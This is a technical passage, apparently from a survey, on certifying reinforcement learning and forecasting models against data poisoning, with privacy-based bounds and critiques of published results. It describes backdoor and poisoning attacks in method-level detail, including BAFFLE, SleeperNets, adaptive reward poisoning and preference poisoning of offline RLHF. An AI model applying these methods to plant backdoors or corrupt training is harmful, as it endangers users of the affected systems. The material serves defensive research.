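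Suppose the company has 10,000 hourly records and estimates how often demand exceeds a threshold, where the true share is one half. If the hours are independent, the estimate with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 is off by more than 0.02 with probability 0.014%. Group privacy then keeps this failure probability below one half for up to 82 altered records. If demand instead stays on one side of the threshold for 100 hours at a time, the data contain only 100 independent values, and the estimate is off by more than 0.02 about two times in three even without an attacker. The group-privacy bound for 82 altered records still holds, but it multiplies a failure probability that is already too high for the bound to be useful.

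Overlapping windows can also make a model look more accurate than it is. If the company assigns windows to training and test sets at random, many test windows will share 31 of their 32 readings with a training window. Holding out the end of each series, as Schuchardt and colleagues did for validation, largely avoids this.

### Protecting a reading, a window or a user

Schuchardt and colleagues also extend their analysis to longer alterations within one series. Their w-event-level guarantee covers changes to any w consecutive readings, and their w-user-level guarantee covers changes to any w readings, consecutive or not. For daily patient counts from several hospitals, a 14-event guarantee covers one stay of up to 14 days, while a 14-user guarantee also covers several shorter stays that total up to 14 days. The table applies their formulas to the example with 32-hour windows and 320 possible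 windows per meter.

| Privacy unit | Windows affected | Chance that a step uses one |
|---|---|---|
| One stored window | 1 | 0.03% |
| One reading | 32 | 1% |
| 10 consecutive readings | 41 | 1.3% |
| Any 10 readings of one meter | 320 | 10% |
| All readings of one meter | 320 | 10% |

A single window is the wrong unit to protect against meter tampering, even though it takes the least noise, because the attacker changes readings before the company cuts them into windows. Protecting ten consecutive readings requires little more noise than protecting one. Ten scattered readings can affect every window of this meter, so to protect against that, the company might as well protect the whole series.

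Accuracy fell moderately in tests on hourly data from 862 traffic sensors. The table shows the forecast error at δ = 10⁻⁷ for DeepAR, a recurrent network that was the most accurate of the four models tested.

| Protected unit | ε | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.124 |
| One reading | 4 | 0.142 |
| Any 2 readings of one sensor | 4 | 0.143 |
| Any 4 readings of one sensor | 4 | 0.145 |
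| Any 8 readings of one sensor | 4 | 0.166 |
| One reading | 0.5 | 0.157 |
| None (repeats the previous day) | – | 0.251 |

On hourly data from 321 electricity consumers, the best private model protecting any 8 readings did slightly worse than non-private exponential smoothing, a classical method (0.066 compared with 0.064, where lower is better).

These privacy experiments included no poisoning attacks, but their guarantees also limit poisoning. At ε = 0.5 per reading, group privacy allows nine altered readings, anywhere among the roughly 15 million in the data set, to raise an outcome's probability from 1% to 90%. With ten, the guarantee no longer limits that probability. For eight readings from one sensor, this guarantee allows the same increase as the one at ε = 4 for any 8 readings, a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Training with the per-reading guarantee gave lower error for all four models,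 and the guarantee also covers readings from different sensors, though its δ for eight readings is 83 times larger.

If an attacker controls one sensor for a while, the company should account for the whole run of altered readings at once instead of multiplying ε by the run's length. Altering two readings can affect as many windows as altering a continuous run one reading longer than a window. The traffic windows span at least 120 hours, so the guarantee with an error of 0.143 also covers five days of continuous tampering, though it allows an outcome's probability to grow by a factor of 55.

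If false readings can differ from the true ones by at most v, the company can also add fresh Gaussian noise to every window during training. Noise with standard deviation 2v on all readings reduces the probability ρr for a single false reading to about a fifth of its value without noise. Schuchardt and colleagues added noise only to the part of each window to be predicted, and the accuracy gains in their tests were small.

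All of these guarantees compare series of equal length, position by position. An attacker who inserts an extra reading shifts all later ones, which can count as altering the rest of the series. Protecting the whole series as one record covers this if its length stays fixed, much like protecting a whole trajectory in reinforcement learning.

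## Offline reinforcement learning: certificates for transitions and trajectories

In reinforcement learning, a program learns to act over many steps instead of labelling one input at a time. In the video game Freeway, for example, the program guides a chicken across a busy road. The state is what the program sees, usually the last few frames of the screen. The action is its choice to move up, move down or stay. Each crossing earns a reward of one point, and the sum of the rewards over one game, or episode, is the return. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

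A transition records the state, action, next state and reward for one step. A trajectory is the sequence of transitions in one episode. In offline reinforcement learning, the program learns its policy from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, without trying out actions during training. This suits robots, cars and hospitals, where trial and error is dangerous, but somebody else has often collected the data.

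### Tampering during and after collection

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two attackers in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They count changed transitions for an attacker who edits the data after collection, and changed trajectories for one who interferes during collection.

Suppose an attacker shows one false frame, at step 10, to the program that records the Freeway games. The program moves the chicken up instead of waiting, a car knocks it back, and every later state differs from what it would have been. A transition-level certificate must count every changed transition, and there may be up to 2,000 of them. Counting whole trajectories works better here because the next game starts afresh, so only one trajectory changes. If the recording program learns between games, however, later trajectories may change too.

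Even an edit made after collection can change several transitions. Programs that play Atari games such as Freeway usually use the last four frames as one state, because a single frame doesn't show which way things are moving. The transition at step t then contains frames t−3 to t in its state and frames t−2 to t+1 in its next state. Frame j is therefore part of five transitions, from step j−1 to step j+3.

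| What the attacker alters | Transitions changed |
|---|---|
| One stored reward or action | 1 |
| One sensor reading, without stacking | up to 2 |
| One frame, with four frames per state | up to 5 |
| w consecutive frames, with four frames per state | up to w + 4 |
| One frame during collection | up to the rest of the trajectory |

If the data set stores every four-frame state separately, an attacker can change a single transition by overwriting one copy of a frame. Storing each frame once and assembling the states during training saves a lot of space, but changing one frame can then alter up to five transitions, so a certificate for 160 transitions covers only 32 scattered frames.

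### Voting on actions

*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first practical certificates for offline reinforcement learning. It adapts partition voting by partitioning the data, keeping each trajectory whole, and training a separate policy on each partition. The policies vote on the action in every state, and the certified radius is again about half the winning action's lead in votes.

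The lead is small in some states, for example when the ball in the game Breakout is about to reach the paddle. Wu and colleagues therefore also tried counting votes over several recent states. In their illustration, six policies split three to three between two actions, so one changed vote can decide the outcome. Over the last seven states, the same policies cast 36 votes for the first action and 6 for the second. Corrupting a policy can now move seven votes, so two corrupted policies still leave the first action ahead by 22 to 20, but a third can reverse the result. The radius therefore rises from 0 to 2.

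Old votes help only if the right action stays the same from one step to the next. The table gives results for 50 partitions, with policies trained using DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the future return of each action. Highway is a driving simulation.

| Environment | Return, one ordinary policy | Return, vote per state | Return, vote over 4 states | Mean radius, per state | Mean radius, over 4 states |
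|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 | 11.7 | 16.8 | 17.2 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 | 15.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 | 13.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 |

In Freeway the chicken mostly moves up, and the longer vote helps slightly. In Breakout and Highway the program has to switch direction often, so the longer vote lowers the return and, in these runs, the radius.

### Searching for the worst episode

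Certifying the action in each state does not by itself certify the return. Suppose an episode has 400 states, of which 399 have a radius of 20 and one has a radius of 2. The mean radius is almost 20, but three changed trajectories may be enough to alter the action in the weakest state. In a road-crossing game, that change could put the agent in front of a car and then lead it through states for which no radius has been computed. The whole episode is guaranteed to stay the same only if the game is deterministic and the number of changed trajectories does not exceed the smallest radius along the way, which is 2 here.

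Wu and colleagues deal with larger budgets by searching through everything the attacker could bring about. For each state they compute the set of actions that could win the vote after K changes. Write n_a for the votes for action a. At best, the attacker raises this to n_a + K, and every rival with more votes than that has to lose the excess. Since the attacker controls only K voters, a can win only if the excesses add up to at most K:

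$$\sum_{a'\neq a}\max\{n_{a'}-n_a-K+t_{a'},\,0\}\le K,$$

where t_{a′} is 1 if a′ would win a tie against a and 0 otherwise. Suppose 30 policies vote for up, 14 for stay and 6 for down. With K = 10, stay can win, because up has an excess of only 6 or 7. Down cannot, because up would have to lose at least 14 votes.

The search begins with K = 0, where the only possible episode is the clean one. It then raises K to the next value at which another action becomes possible in some state, plays out each new branch to its end, and records the lowest return found so far. That value is a lower bound on the return under any attack with K changes.

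The method needs a finite list of actions to branch on, so it can't handle continuous actions such as a steering angle. It also needs a deterministic environment, in which each action leads to one known next state. For random environments, Wu and colleagues suggest sampling the next state repeatedly, which would give a bound that holds with high probability. For votes over several states, they prove that finding the exact set of possible actions is NP-complete, so they use a larger set that is easier to compute, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

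The tree grows quickly with episode length, so the search covered only the first 400 steps in Freeway and the first 75 in Breakout. Over those steps, the clean policies scored 4 and 2 points, respectively.

### A bound on the average return

Liu and colleagues avoid the search by making the learner differentially private. They use DP-SGD to protect against edited transitions and DP-FedAvg to protect against tampering during collection. DP-FedAvg is a federated algorithm that clips user updates, and they apply it with trajectories in place of users. The return is a function of the trained policy and of environment randomness that is independent of the training data, so the privacy guarantee extends to it by post-processing. This holds for discrete or continuous actions and for deterministic or random environments.

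Their theorem uses Rényi differential privacy directly. Suppose that changing up to k records gives a Rényi divergence of order α of at most ρ. For every set S of policies, this implies

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le\big(e^{\rho}\Pr[M(\tilde D)\in S]\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

Let C be the return that a trained policy earns on average over the environment's randomness, let C lie between 0 and b, and let J be the average of C over training runs. As in the proof for regressions, J is the area under the tail probabilities:

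$$J(D)=\int_0^b\Pr[C(M(D))>a]\,da\le\int_0^b\big(e^{\rho}\Pr[C(M(\tilde D))>a]\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}da\le b^{1/\alpha}\big(e^{\rho}J(\tilde D)\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

The last step is Hölder's inequality. Solving for the return after poisoning, and measuring returns as shares of the maximum b, gives

$$\frac{J(\tilde D)}{b}\ge e^{-\rho}\left(\frac{J(D)}{b}\right)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}.$$

For returns that can be negative, Liu and colleagues bound the positive and negative parts separately.

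Suppose a Freeway policy can score at most 20 points, clean training gives 16 on average, and ρ = 0.5 at α = 10 for the attack. The Rényi bound then guarantees e^(−0.5) × 0.8^(10/9) ≈ 0.47 of the maximum score, or 9.5 points. Converting the same guarantee to an (ε, δ) pair and applying the bound for such pairs gives 4.5 points at δ = 0.001 and 6.6 at the best possible δ. The Rényi version was also better throughout the experiments.

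The provider has to estimate the clean average of 16 from actual games. Liu and colleagues use an inequality for independent samples. With 500 games and 99.9% confidence, it requires subtracting 8.7% of the maximum from the observed average, which lowers the example's bound from 9.5 to 8.3 points. Their printed formula adds this correction instead, which would make the bound too high if their code did the same. The 500 games also come from only 50 trained policies, ten games each, so they are not independent samples of the training process. Treating each policy's average as one sample is safe, but it raises the correction to 27.6% of the maximum and lowers the bound to 5.9 points.

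Like other expected-cost certificates, this one bounds an average over training runs. A guaranteed average of 9.5 out of 20 could still hold if about 53% of the runs produced a policy that never gets the chicken across.

### The test for a single action

For discrete actions, Liu and colleagues also certify the action in a given state. Let p₁ be the share of training runs whose policy picks the most common action and p₂ the share for the runner-up. Applying the Rényi inequality to both shares, the most common action stays ahead after k changes if

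$$e^{-\rho}\,p_1^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)}>\big(e^{\rho}p_2\big)^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}.$$

The provider estimates the shares from 50 trained policies. Even if all 50 move up, with three actions and 99.9% confidence the provider can only conclude that p₁ is at least 85.2% and p₂ at most 14.8%. At α = 10, the test then holds for ρ up to 0.81. A binary search finds the largest k whose ρ passes the test.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each state separately. Over a Freeway game of 2,000 steps, the permitted error probabilities add up to 2, so there is no guarantee that all the certified actions are correct. Requiring 99.9% confidence for the whole game would lower the estimate of p₁ for a unanimous vote to 73.2%.

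The action certificate applies to the majority vote of many policies, while the reward bound applies to the average return of policies used one at a time. The reward bound therefore does not cover the return of the majority vote, which may be higher or lower than that average.

### Results on three games

Liu and colleagues tested their method on the games Freeway and Breakout and on Half Cheetah, a simulated robot with continuous actions. Each data set had 2 million transitions, split into 976 trajectories for Freeway, 3,648 for Breakout and 2,000 for Half Cheetah. The table shows the results for DQN, with the noise given as a multiple of the clipping length. It also includes results for COPA's per-state vote over 50 partitions for comparison.

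| Game | Training | Clean return | Mean radius, transitions | Mean radius, trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | No noise | 20.1 | – | – |
| Freeway | Noise 1 | 16.9 | 128.1 | 32.6 |
| Freeway | Noise 2 | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Freeway | Noise 3 | 16.0 | 160.0 | 102.4 |
| Freeway | COPA | 16.4 | – | 10.1 |
| Breakout | No noise | 385.4 | – | – |
| Breakout | Noise 1 | 366.6 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
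| Breakout | Noise 1.5 | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |
| Breakout | Noise 2 | 268.4 | 17.7 | 16.9 |
| Breakout | COPA | 325.7 | – | 6.6 |

At a similar clean return, the private policies' mean radius for trajectories is almost six times COPA's in Freeway but only 15% larger in Breakout. At the lowest noise, COPA has the larger radius in Breakout. The paper's claim of certified radii five times as large refers to the best state rather than the average. The best-state radii are 66 compared with COPA's 13 in Freeway, and 99 compared with COPA's 25 in Breakout.

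Each state contains four frames, so the mean radius of 3.4 transitions in Breakout does not cover even one altered frame. All the transition radii are far smaller than a whole trajectory, which has about 2,050 transitions in Freeway and 550 in Breakout.

Only the reward bound applies to Half Cheetah, because the action test requires discrete actions. The clean return fell from 96.5 without noise to 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4 at noise levels of 1, 2 and 3.

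### Whether 7% compares with 0.008%

Liu and colleagues' main result is a bound on reward. In Freeway, it guarantees at least half of the clean return with up to 7.17% of the trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. In Breakout, the shares are 2.05% and 0.0075%. These figures suggest an improvement by a factor of about 900 in Freeway and 270 in Breakout.

In the new data sets, 7.17% is 70 of 976 trajectories for Freeway and 2.05% is 75 of 3,648 for Breakout. COPA's percentages refer to Wu and colleagues' own data sets, which had 121,892 trajectories for Freeway and 209,049 for Breakout, so they stand for about 10 and 16 trajectories. In the new data sets, the same percentages would be less than a third of one trajectory. Counted in trajectories, the improvement is a factor of about seven in Freeway and five in Breakout. Partition voting with 50 policies can never certify more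 than 25 changes, whatever the size of the data set, so expressing its certificates as a percentage of a large data set makes it look especially weak.

Even the counts are not directly comparable. COPA's bound covers the first 400 or 75 steps of one particular game and holds with certainty for the deployed vote. The newer bound, from Liu and colleagues, covers full games, but only on average over training runs. Liu and colleagues define an alteration as one change, whereas COPA counts it as two, a deletion and an addition. The standard accounting for DP-SGD and DP-FedAvg covers additions and deletions, so unless they adjusted it, their 70 changes cover 35 altered trajectories.

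The trajectory figures raise a more serious doubt. In DP-FedAvg, the final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all noisy updates. If each round samples 32 of the 976 Freeway trajectories, as the stated batch size suggests, 70 poisoned trajectories contribute about 2.3 clipped updates per round. Over ten rounds they can shift the weights by 23 clipping lengths in one direction, while the accumulated noise at the highest level tested has a standard deviation of 9.5 clipping lengths. A valid privacy proof must allow for this shift of 2.4 standard deviations, which could cut the average return by more than half even if 99% of clean runs earned the maximum. It also seems unlikely that an agent could learn to play Freeway in only ten rounds.

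The paper's experimental settings omit the number of rounds. For the guarantee on k changed records, the paper cites the same group's 2023 work on DP-SGD. Saxena and colleagues found an error in that work's proof, which assumes that k records together can move the gradient sum by only one clipping length. If the new calculations repeat that error, 7.17% is too high. The figure could still be right if each round sampled far fewer than 32 trajectories.

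The transition radii look more plausible. With batches of 32 from 2 million transitions, a million training steps would use 160 altered transitions about 2,600 times in total. The accumulated noise has a standard deviation of 3,000 clipping lengths, so the shift would be 0.85 standard deviations, which a unanimous vote of 50 policies can tolerate.

### Attacks on offline data sets

Liu and colleagues also attacked their Half Cheetah policies, trained at noise level 2. In some trajectories, they either replaced the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1 or multiplied them by −1.

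| Altered trajectories | Return, random rewards | Return, reversed rewards | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0 | 87.0 | – |
| 200 of 2,000 | 79.7 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| 400 of 2,000 | 75.9 | 61.0 | 23.2 |

The returns stayed well above the certified minimum, but neither attack adapts to the defense or changes any states or actions, so the results can't settle the question about the accounting.

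*BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022) plants backdoors in offline data without access to the environment or the training process. The attacker first trains a policy on the same data to get as little reward as possible. This policy supplies specific bad actions to teach, whereas relabelling good actions with low rewards would only teach a policy to avoid them. The attacker then adds a trigger to some recorded states, replaces the recorded actions with those the bad policy would choose, and assigns a reward higher than 75% of those in the data. A policy trained on the poisoned data learns that the harmful action brings high reward when the trigger is present. For three simulated robots, the trigger was a set of ordinary-looking velocity readings. For a simulated car, it was a white patch covering less than 1% of the image.

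Gong and colleagues replaced 10% of the transitions and trained policies with nine algorithms. Without the trigger, returns fell by only 3.4% on average over the four tasks. Showing the trigger for 20 consecutive steps reduced returns by 47% to 65%, depending on the task. Further training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor, and two common methods for finding poisoned records mostly failed.

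Both kinds of certificate cover far fewer changes than this attack makes. The attack alters 10% of the Half Cheetah data that Gong and colleagues used, or 100,000 transitions, whereas the mean certified radius in Freeway is 160. Because the attack picks transitions at random, a trajectory of 1,000 steps contains about 100 altered ones, and nearly every trajectory is poisoned. If the same number of altered transitions were concentrated in whole trajectories, only a tenth of the trajectories would be affected.

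The reward bounds hold only if the deployed policy runs in an unaltered environment, so they do not limit the damage once the attacker adds the trigger, such as a sign on the road. An action certificate still applies to a state that contains the trigger, but it guarantees only that the policy takes the action it would have taken after clean training.

Newer attacks are more targeted. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an attack on coverage, meaning how well the recorded data represent the situations the learned policy will meet. It measures coverage over sequences of steps and finds that poor coverage exponentially increases the bound on the learner's estimation error. An attacker may therefore need to change only a few sequences if they are the only recorded examples of a necessary maneuver.

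*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticizes earlier attacks for setting rigid limits on each local change, and instead distributes a perturbation budget unevenly over the data. The certificates count a slightly changed transition the same as a completely replaced one, so an attack that makes tiny changes to most of the data set exceeds every budget in the tables above, even if its total effect is small.

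*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) defends against poisoning. It uses a small set of vetted data to train a classifier that recognizes good trajectories, then gives other trajectories less weight when the policy learns to imitate the data. It needs no knowledge of the attack. To combine it with a privacy certificate, the provider would have to train the classifier with differential privacy too, because the classifier also learns from the suspect data.

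*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) concerns a different kind of record, a human judgment about which of two answers is better. In offline RLHF, a language model learns from a fixed set of these judgments. The natural unit for a certificate is one judgment, or all of one person's judgments if an attacker can sign up as an annotator.

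## Online reinforcement learning: when a poisoned policy collects the next data

An online learner collects its own data as it acts, records what follows, updates its policy and acts again. Suppose a physiotherapy app coaches 10,000 patients one after another, for five days each. Every morning the patient reports a pain level from 1 to 10, and the app picks one of three exercise plans. In the evening the patient rates the day between 0 and 1. Each patient's five days form one episode, after which the app updates its policy.

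If the first patient gives one false rating, the policy changes slightly, so the second patient may get a different plan and report different pain. The third patient then gets a policy trained on both episodes. All 10,000 recorded episodes may differ from those of an honest run, even though the attacker falsified only one rating. With ε = 0.1 per episode, group privacy raises ε to 1,000, and the bound no longer rules anything out.

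### Comparing users instead of recordings

*Private Reinforcement Learning with PAC and Regret Guarantees* (Vietri, Balle and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by changing what counts as the input. It represents each user as a tree of the user's responses to every possible sequence of actions. For the app, choosing among three plans on each of five days gives 243 sequences, and the learner sees only one path through the tree. Two inputs are neighbors if they differ in one user's tree. When the first patient lies, the app follows a different path through the second patient's tree, but the tree itself stays the same, so one lying patient counts as one change.

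Ordinary differential privacy would ask too much here, because the plans for a patient have to depend on that patient's own pain. Joint differential privacy leaves those plans out. Let U be the sequence of users, and let M₋ₜ(U) be the final policy together with the actions sent to everyone except user t. The learner is ε-jointly differentially private if, for every t, every U and U′ that differ only in user t, and every event E,

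$$\Pr[M_{-t}(U)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M_{-t}(U')\in E].$$

A poisoning bound follows by the usual chain. Let K be a set of k corrupted users, and let E concern only the final policy and the actions sent to users outside K. Replace the honest users in K with corrupted ones, one at a time. E never involves the actions sent to the user being replaced, so the definition applies at every step:

$$\Pr[M_{-K}(\tilde U)\in E]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\Pr[M_{-K}(U)\in E].$$

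An honest patient's ratings depend only on that patient's tree and the plans the patient receives, so the bound covers them by post-processing. The expected sum of the honest patients' ratings is at least e^(−kε) times its clean value. A patient who returns for a second episode counts twice, as does an attacker with two accounts.

### Why later episodes add no loss

Vietri and colleagues' algorithm, PUCB, keeps running counts for each day of how often it chose each plan at each pain level, what ratings followed, and which pain level came next. It adds noise to these counts and computes each policy from the noisy counts alone. The noise comes from the binary tree mechanism, which stores noisy sums over blocks of users, so each user affects only a few sums instead of every later total.

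The privacy proof claims that changing one user changes the streams of visits by at most H entries in total, where H is the length of an episode. Read literally, this is false, because the changed user alters later policies and therefore later visits. The argument can be repaired by fixing one possible sequence o of noisy counts. That sequence determines every policy, and so also the path through every unchanged user's tree. Let x(o, U) be the resulting stream of true records, and let p_x(o) be the probability that the counters release o on a fixed stream x. The streams x(o, U) and x(o, U′) differ only in episode t, so if the counters are ε-private,

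$$\Pr[o\mid U]=p_{x(o,U)}(o)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,p_{x(o,U')}(o)=e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[o\mid U'].$$

Summing over all sequences in an event gives the privacy guarantee. Later episodes add no privacy loss, as long as users affect one another only through the noisy counts.

The number H also needs correcting, because swapping one user for another can remove H visits and add H different ones, which changes 2H entries. With the paper's prescribed noise, the privacy loss from a swapped user is therefore up to 2ε, and doubling the noise brings it back to ε. The loss is smaller for a patient who lies only about ratings. PUCB keeps its policy fixed during an episode, so a false rating changes one entry in one rating total, for a privacy loss of ε/(3H). The table applies this to the app with the prescribed noise at ε = 0.1.

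| What each corrupted patient falsifies | Loss per patient | Fewest patients who could halve the honest ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.2 | 4 |
| All five ratings | 0.033 | 21 |
| One rating | 0.0067 | 104 |

The false rating in the first episode thus costs 0.0067 instead of 1,000.

At this level of noise, the app would learn practically nothing from its patients or from attackers. PUCB treats a plan as potentially perfect until its noisy count passes a threshold. With a permitted failure probability of 1%, the paper's formula gives a threshold of about 930,000 visits for the app, over ninety times the number of patients. If visits were spread evenly over pain levels and plans, it would take roughly 200 million patients to pass the threshold.

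In the long run the cost of privacy fades. Regret is the total reward that a learner loses compared with the best policy. With S states, A actions and T episodes, PUCB's regret is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

$$H^2\sqrt{SAT}+\frac{S^2AH^3}{\varepsilon}.$$

Only the second term depends on ε, and it hardly grows with T. *Differentially Private Regret Minimization in Episodic Markov Decision Processes* (Chowdhury and Zhou, 2021) also finds that joint privacy adds only a lower-order term, whereas local privacy, where users add their own noise, multiplies the regret.

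### Attackers who watch the learner

A fixed tree describes a user who settles all responses in advance, but a real attacker might study the app's latest policy before deciding how to lie. Work on continual release, in which an algorithm publishes a new output after every record, covers this case. In *Separating Oblivious and Adaptive Differential Privacy under Continual Observation*, Bun, Gaboardi and Wagaman (2026) define privacy against such an attacker using a game. The attacker picks each record after seeing all earlier outputs, and at one step submits two records, of which the algorithm receives only one. The algorithm is private if the attacker can hardly tell which one it received.

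If δ = 0, an algorithm that is private for streams fixed in advance is also private in this game. As in the argument for PUCB, the inequality holds separately for every sequence of outputs, so it doesn't matter how the attacker reacted to them.

When δ is above zero, a privacy guarantee for streams fixed in advance can fail completely against an attacker who adapts to the outputs. Bun and colleagues describe an algorithm that holds a sensitive data set and first publishes a random code. It then outputs 0 at every step unless an incoming record matches the code, in which case it reveals the whole data set. With a 40-bit code and a million steps, this algorithm has ε = 0 and δ of about 10⁻⁶ for streams fixed in advance. But an attacker who reads the code and submits it as the next record always triggers the release, so a poisoning certificate computed from that δ would be worthless.

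The usual tools remain private even when an attacker chooses the data stream adaptively. *The Price of Differential Privacy under Continual Observation* (Jain, Raskhodnikova and colleagues, 2021) states this for its mechanisms, including those built from binary tree counters. Rényi accounting for Gaussian noise also covers adaptive streams. A provider still has to check that the particular proof it relies on covers adaptive inputs.

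### Where the argument fails

The repaired proof holds only if every unchanged user responds the same way once the policies are fixed. This condition fails when changes to the environment persist from one episode to the next. If the first patient damages a shared exercise machine or persuades other patients to exaggerate their pain, later trees change too. k must then count every changed tree, as with any alteration that spreads before collection. A warehouse robot that starts each episode where the last one ended has the same problem, since a single alteration may affect all later episodes.

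Information can also reach later episodes without passing through the noise. Many deep learners scale observations by a running average, explore more in states they have rarely visited, or replay surprising transitions more often. Each of these uses the raw data, so each needs its own noise or must be included in the sensitivity calculation. If the learner updates after a fixed number of steps, a false episode of unusual length also moves later episodes into different updates. Updating after a fixed number of episodes avoids this.

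A privacy accountant designed for a fixed data set can also give the wrong ε. Suppose a learner draws batches of 32 from a replay buffer, its store of past transitions, which grows from 1,000 to a million. An altered transition among the first 1,000 has a 3.2% chance of entering a batch at first and a 0.0032% chance at the end. Computing the privacy loss from the final buffer size therefore understates the early sampling probability by a factor of 1,000.

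### Attacks during training

An attacker who watches the learner can be far more efficient than one who doesn't. In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) attacked Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. The attacker could change the reward at every step by at most Δ. On a chain of five states, the attacker's goal was to make the agent walk into a wall whenever it reached the left end.

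With Δ = 0.2, an attack that ignored the agent's current estimates left the agent off the target policy for about 9,430 of 100,000 steps. With Δ = 1, an attack that adapted to those estimates needed about 30 steps, and an improved version needed 13. Much of this advantage depended on the larger limit Δ, since at Δ = 0.1 adaptive attacks did no better than non-adaptive ones.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a certificate that limits the size of the changes instead of their number. If future rewards lose a share 1 − γ of their value with each step, altering every reward by Δ can shift an estimate by at most

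$$\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta+\dots=\frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the best action leads every other action by more than twice this amount, the agent eventually learns the right policy despite the attack. On the chain, with γ = 0.9, this protects the agent up to Δ = 0.0069. Attacks succeeded at 0.1, the smallest limit tested, so it is unclear whether they can succeed at values in between. The theorem also assumes a learning rate that shrinks over time, while in the experiments it stayed at 0.9.

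An attacker can poison a deep reinforcement learning agent without knowing its learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made agents learn poor policies under these conditions by corrupting rewards on a small fraction of steps.

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) planted backdoors in agents trained with PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. The attacker, who has broken into the training computer, waits until an episode ends, then adds a trigger to a few recorded states and rewards the target action there. The attacker subtracts from that reward an estimate of what the agent would earn afterwards, so that the target action looks best whatever its consequences. The attacker also corrects the reward one step earlier to keep the values of ordinary states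 unchanged.

Rathbun and colleagues report a backdoor attack that succeeded 100% of the time on six tasks, including driving, video games and stock trading, while the agents kept at least 96.5% of their normal return. Poisoning rates were below 0.05%, and only 0.001% on Breakout, because the attacker stopped poisoning whenever the backdoor already worked every time. In a run of ten million steps, 0.001% is 100 steps. If these fall in 100 different episodes, even a privacy guarantee of ε = 0.01 per episode allows the attacker to multiply an outcome's probability by up to e, or about 2.7. The privacy proof also assumes the attacker can't read or switch off the noise, which is doubtful for someone who controls the training computer.

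Later attacks need less control over rewards:

- *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) keeps altered rewards within realistic bounds, and two existing defenses fall short against it.
- *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) plants a backdoor through the simulator without touching rewards. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, its best setting succeeded 98.1% of the time with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Raising the rate to 2% lowered this to 85.8%.
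- *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tests backdoors on real robots with a 5% budget. An older attack succeeded in 57% of trials. The paper's own attack did better, and its robots still reached their goal in 89.1% of trials without the trigger.

### Certificates that need no privacy

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, certify learners against an attacker who sees the current parameters θ before choosing each poisoned record. Every arriving record is poisoned with a fixed probability q. The attacker's task is then itself a reinforcement learning problem, with θ as the state and the poisoned record z as the action. For any function λ, the attacker's long-run average gain ℓ is at most

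$$\sup_{\theta,z}\;\Big(\mathbb E[\lambda(\theta')\mid\theta,z]+\ell(\theta)-\lambda(\theta)\Big),$$

where θ′ is the parameter after the next update. In the long run θ and θ′ have the same distribution, so the two λ terms cancel on average and leave the average gain, which can't exceed the largest value of the bracket.

Suppose a learner tracks an average by the rule θ′ = (1 − η)θ + ηz. Honest records average 0, and the attacker wants θ as high as possible. With ℓ(θ) = θ and λ(θ) = θ/η, everything in the bracket cancels except qz. If 5% of records are poisoned (q = 0.05) and none exceeds 1, no strategy, even an adaptive one, can push the long-run average of θ above 0.05.

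Bose and colleagues computed such bounds for linear image classifiers with 1% to 5% of records poisoned, and for a linear model that scores the helpfulness of chatbot answers. Every attack they tried on the image classifiers did less damage than the bounds allow. They leave deep learning to future work. They also assume that clean records come from a fixed distribution that the learner doesn't influence, so the computed certificates cover attackers who react to the model but not a policy that changes which data it collects.

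Regret bounds for corruption-robust learning do include that feedback. They measure the attack by C, the total corruption in rewards and transitions. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (2019), C multiplies √T, where T is the number of episodes. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this to √T + C for problems with finitely many states, without knowing C in advance. Ignoring constants, for a million episodes with C = 1,000, the first bound is a million, which is no guarantee, and the second is 2,000.

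No algorithm can avoid an added loss proportional to C in general. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) proves that on some problems of dimension d, every algorithm loses at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64. For bandits, which are reinforcement learning with one-step episodes, Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, achieve regret of d√T + dC even if the attacker sees each action before corrupting its reward. Such an attacker can wait for actions the learner rarely picks. If the learner picks an action 1% of the time and multiplies its reward by 100 to compensate, one unit of corruption becomes 100 units.

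Privacy leads to a bound of the same kind. PUCB computes every policy from private counts, so k corrupted users can multiply its expected regret by at most e^(kε). Choosing ε = 1/k, with the noise doubled as above, limits the regret to about e times

$$H^2\sqrt{SAT}+k\,S^2AH^3,$$

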